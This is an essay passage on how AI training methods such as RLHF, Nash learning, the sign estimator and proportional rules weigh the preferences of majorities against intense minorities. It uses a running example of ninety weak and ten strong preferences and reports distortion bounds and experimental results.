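They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. This in effect gives a veto to whoever objects most, which is useful when the objection is about harm. But the disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions,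 so it doesn't show how the method would treat a minority of people.

### Strength and inconsistent choices

So far we have assumed that people always choose the answer they prefer. Real people are less consistent, and *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer with strength *s* chooses it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), so people choose the other answer more often when their preference is weak.

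Whether this is enough to help the ten depends on how consistent everyone is. In each row of this table, the ten care 20 times as much as the ninety:

| Strength of the ninety | Strength of the ten | How often each of the ninety chooses A | How often each of the ten chooses B | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 20 | 73% | 100% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 55% | 98% | 49.7% |
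| 0.05 | 1 | 51% | 73% | 48.8% |

When the ninety choose almost at random, B wins narrowly. For weak preferences, the chance of choosing an answer rises roughly in proportion to the strength of the preference, so counting choices gives nearly the same result as adding up strengths. For strong preferences, the chance is already close to 100%, so it can barely rise further.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that 70% of people with a strength of 1 always beat 30% with a strength of 3 or more, although the 30% have the larger total strength. The running example also meets the conditions of their proof.

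Aouad and colleagues then work out how much each person counts when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The reward model learns a weighted average of everyone's preferences, in which people who waver get the most weight and people who are nearly always sure get very little. A person's influence on the average is their weight multiplied by the strength of their preferences. Because the weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to strength, the influence levels off instead of falling to zero. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the people who care most are ignored in the limit. If strength refers to a typical comparison, a person with a strength of 20 has about 1.9 times the influence of a person with a strength of 1, and the ratio stays below 2 however strong the preference. To win, the ten would each need nine times the influence of a person in the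 majority.

Aouad and colleagues' alternative, the sign estimator, learns only from which answer most people choose in each pair. In simulations with AI models of real users, it disagreed with the population's average preference 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the standard method. It is sure to match the average only if preferences are spread symmetrically around it. Preferences in the running example are very lopsided, with ninety people slightly preferring A and ten strongly preferring the other option, so the sign estimator also chooses A. Under this method, a group's influence depends on its size, so the option with the larger total strength of preference wins only when most people also prefer it.

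### How bad can it get?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value a training method loses in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their measure, distortion, is the best possible average value to users divided by the average value the method achieves. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and *β* describes how reliably people choose the better answer. At a *β* of 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

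If each person makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*))/(1 − *e*^(−*β*)).

This is about 1.1 when *β* is 1 and 2.5 when *β* is 5. In the second case, even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average. More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strong people's preferences are.

RLHF's worst case is at least about twice this limit when *β* is large. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, roughly matches the limit. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other would beat in pairwise comparisons. Companies usually keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour during training. Gölz and colleagues show that this constraint can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with *β*, or without bound if the pairs people compare are related in certain ways.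 Nash learning still roughly matches the limit under this constraint.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that real chatbots do this badly. A method with a better guarantee doesn't necessarily help an intense minority, either. With two answers, Nash learning picks whichever wins more choices, so A wins the running example with 66% of choices, just as it does under RLHF. In both methods, the strength of a preference counts only as far as it makes people choose more consistently.

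*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tries to measure the strength of people's preferences by how long they take to choose. In its model, people decide faster when they care more, and a suitably weighted average of response times recovers the population's average preference, even when choices are anonymous. If the model is right, a group's influence would depend on how strongly its members feel. But people may also choose quickly because an answer is short or because they want to finish the survey, and anyone who knows that speed counts can click faster.

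### Answering in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a machine to give each group's favourite answer about as often as the group's share of the population. They set four requirements, or axioms:

- Ranking an answer higher never makes the machine less likely to give it.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the machine favours it.
- Each group's favourite gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's proportional share.
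- A group that lies about its ranking can't raise its favourite's probability beyond a limit that depends on the group's size.

A random ballot meets all four, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to run one. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although A would then be nobody's favourite.

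Kim and colleagues' algorithm finds each answer's lowest share of support in head-to-head comparisons with the other answers. If A's lowest share is 40%, at most 40% of people can have A as their favourite. The machine gives each answer with a probability proportional to this upper limit. In the three-way tie, every answer has a limit of 50%, so each is given a third of the time. A group with half the population therefore gets two thirds of its proportional share, while the answer that nobody ranks first also gets a third.

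With only A and B, the limits are 90% and 10%, so the result is exactly proportional. Adding the nine answers that made B win under the Borda count doesn't change this, because each of them loses every comparison with B. A group's influence here depends on its size, and only first choices count towards it.

The protection against lying is weaker. In theory, a group of 10% could lie to raise its favourite answer's probability to as much as 55%, although it can gain nothing by lying when there are only two answers.

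Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share, compared with nothing under RLHF or Nash learning. But people preferred the algorithm's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice. Designers can adjust a setting to move between the two results, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee groups a share and always choose an answer that beats all the others.

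The results for language models were weaker. When 1,000 simulated people disagreed about their favourite of ten colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, compared with nothing under a standard training method. On more realistic prompts, the worst-served group got 50% of its share instead of 38% when people differed over style, and 14% instead of 13% when they differed over level of expertise. Another language model supplied the preferences and sorted the answers into groups, which adds noise.

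A proportional chatbot would mention the grant in one conversation out of ten, regardless of who was asking, so nine out of ten low-income students still wouldn't hear about it.

### Peters's three proposals

Peters suggests dividing a machine's decisions over time, using proportional rules such as Phragmén's. His first proposal is that several language models write a text together by voting on each small piece. A committee drafting a compromise could have one model for each member, and users could give the models different weights.

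Peters describes how this could fail, using the example of a model instructed to add as many emojis as possible. If it loses the first few hundred votes, the text will be long and have no emojis, and the model may treat adding one as inconsistent. It would then vote with the majority and never use the influence it has saved up. Running ten models also costs at least ten times as much as running one.

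His second proposal concerns the rater choices used to train a chatbot. Suppose that 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If a company settles each prompt separately by majority rule, the 60% win every time. A proportional rule would keep track of each rater across prompts and let the 40% win on about 40% of the prompts.

That requires data on who made each choice. Even then, Peters worries that later stages of training could undo the proportionality, and the arithmetic suggests he is right to worry. If the reward model can't predict which prompts favour emojis, it learns that answers without them win 60% of the time. A chatbot that maximises the reward model's score then uses no emojis, and the 40% who prefer them again get nothing. The proportional rule would have to apply to the chatbot's behaviour as well as its training data.

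Peters also points out that raters' choices mix taste with judgements about which answer is correct. Using emojis in proportion to the share of raters who like them is harmless, but if 40% of raters believed something false, few people would want the chatbot to repeat it 40% of the time.

The third proposal is virtual democracy, in which a separate model learns each person's preferences and votes for them on every future decision. The result depends on the voting rule, and Peters suggests the proportional rules that Chandak and colleagues tested on dilemmas about self-driving cars. In their current form, all three proposals rely on approval votes, so a group's influence depends on its size (or the weights a user assigns) and not on how strongly its members feel.

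According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, developers had not yet applied methods based on social choice theory to widely available models.

### Who sets the weights?

For all these methods, somebody has to choose which people and which judgements to include. In the grant example, low-income students would be a minority in the data even if they were a majority of all students, because the company asked only its customers.

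Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, which data to use, how to label the data and what the system should aim for. A small number of developers usually make these choices now, so other people's preferences have little direct influence, however strong or widely shared they are.

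Bachmann and colleagues think different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that the public should decide those weights democratically, for example through a council that deliberates with advice from experts. They don't propose a fixed replacement rule, so neither a group's size nor the strength of its preferences would set its influence in advance.

But the council also needs a decision rule. If it represents the ninety and the ten in proportion and votes by majority rule, the ninety can give everyone equal weight on each decision and win every vote. The ten would have to persuade at least some of the ninety that each of the ten deserves more than nine times the weight of each of the ninety. They would have had to make the same case about B itself.
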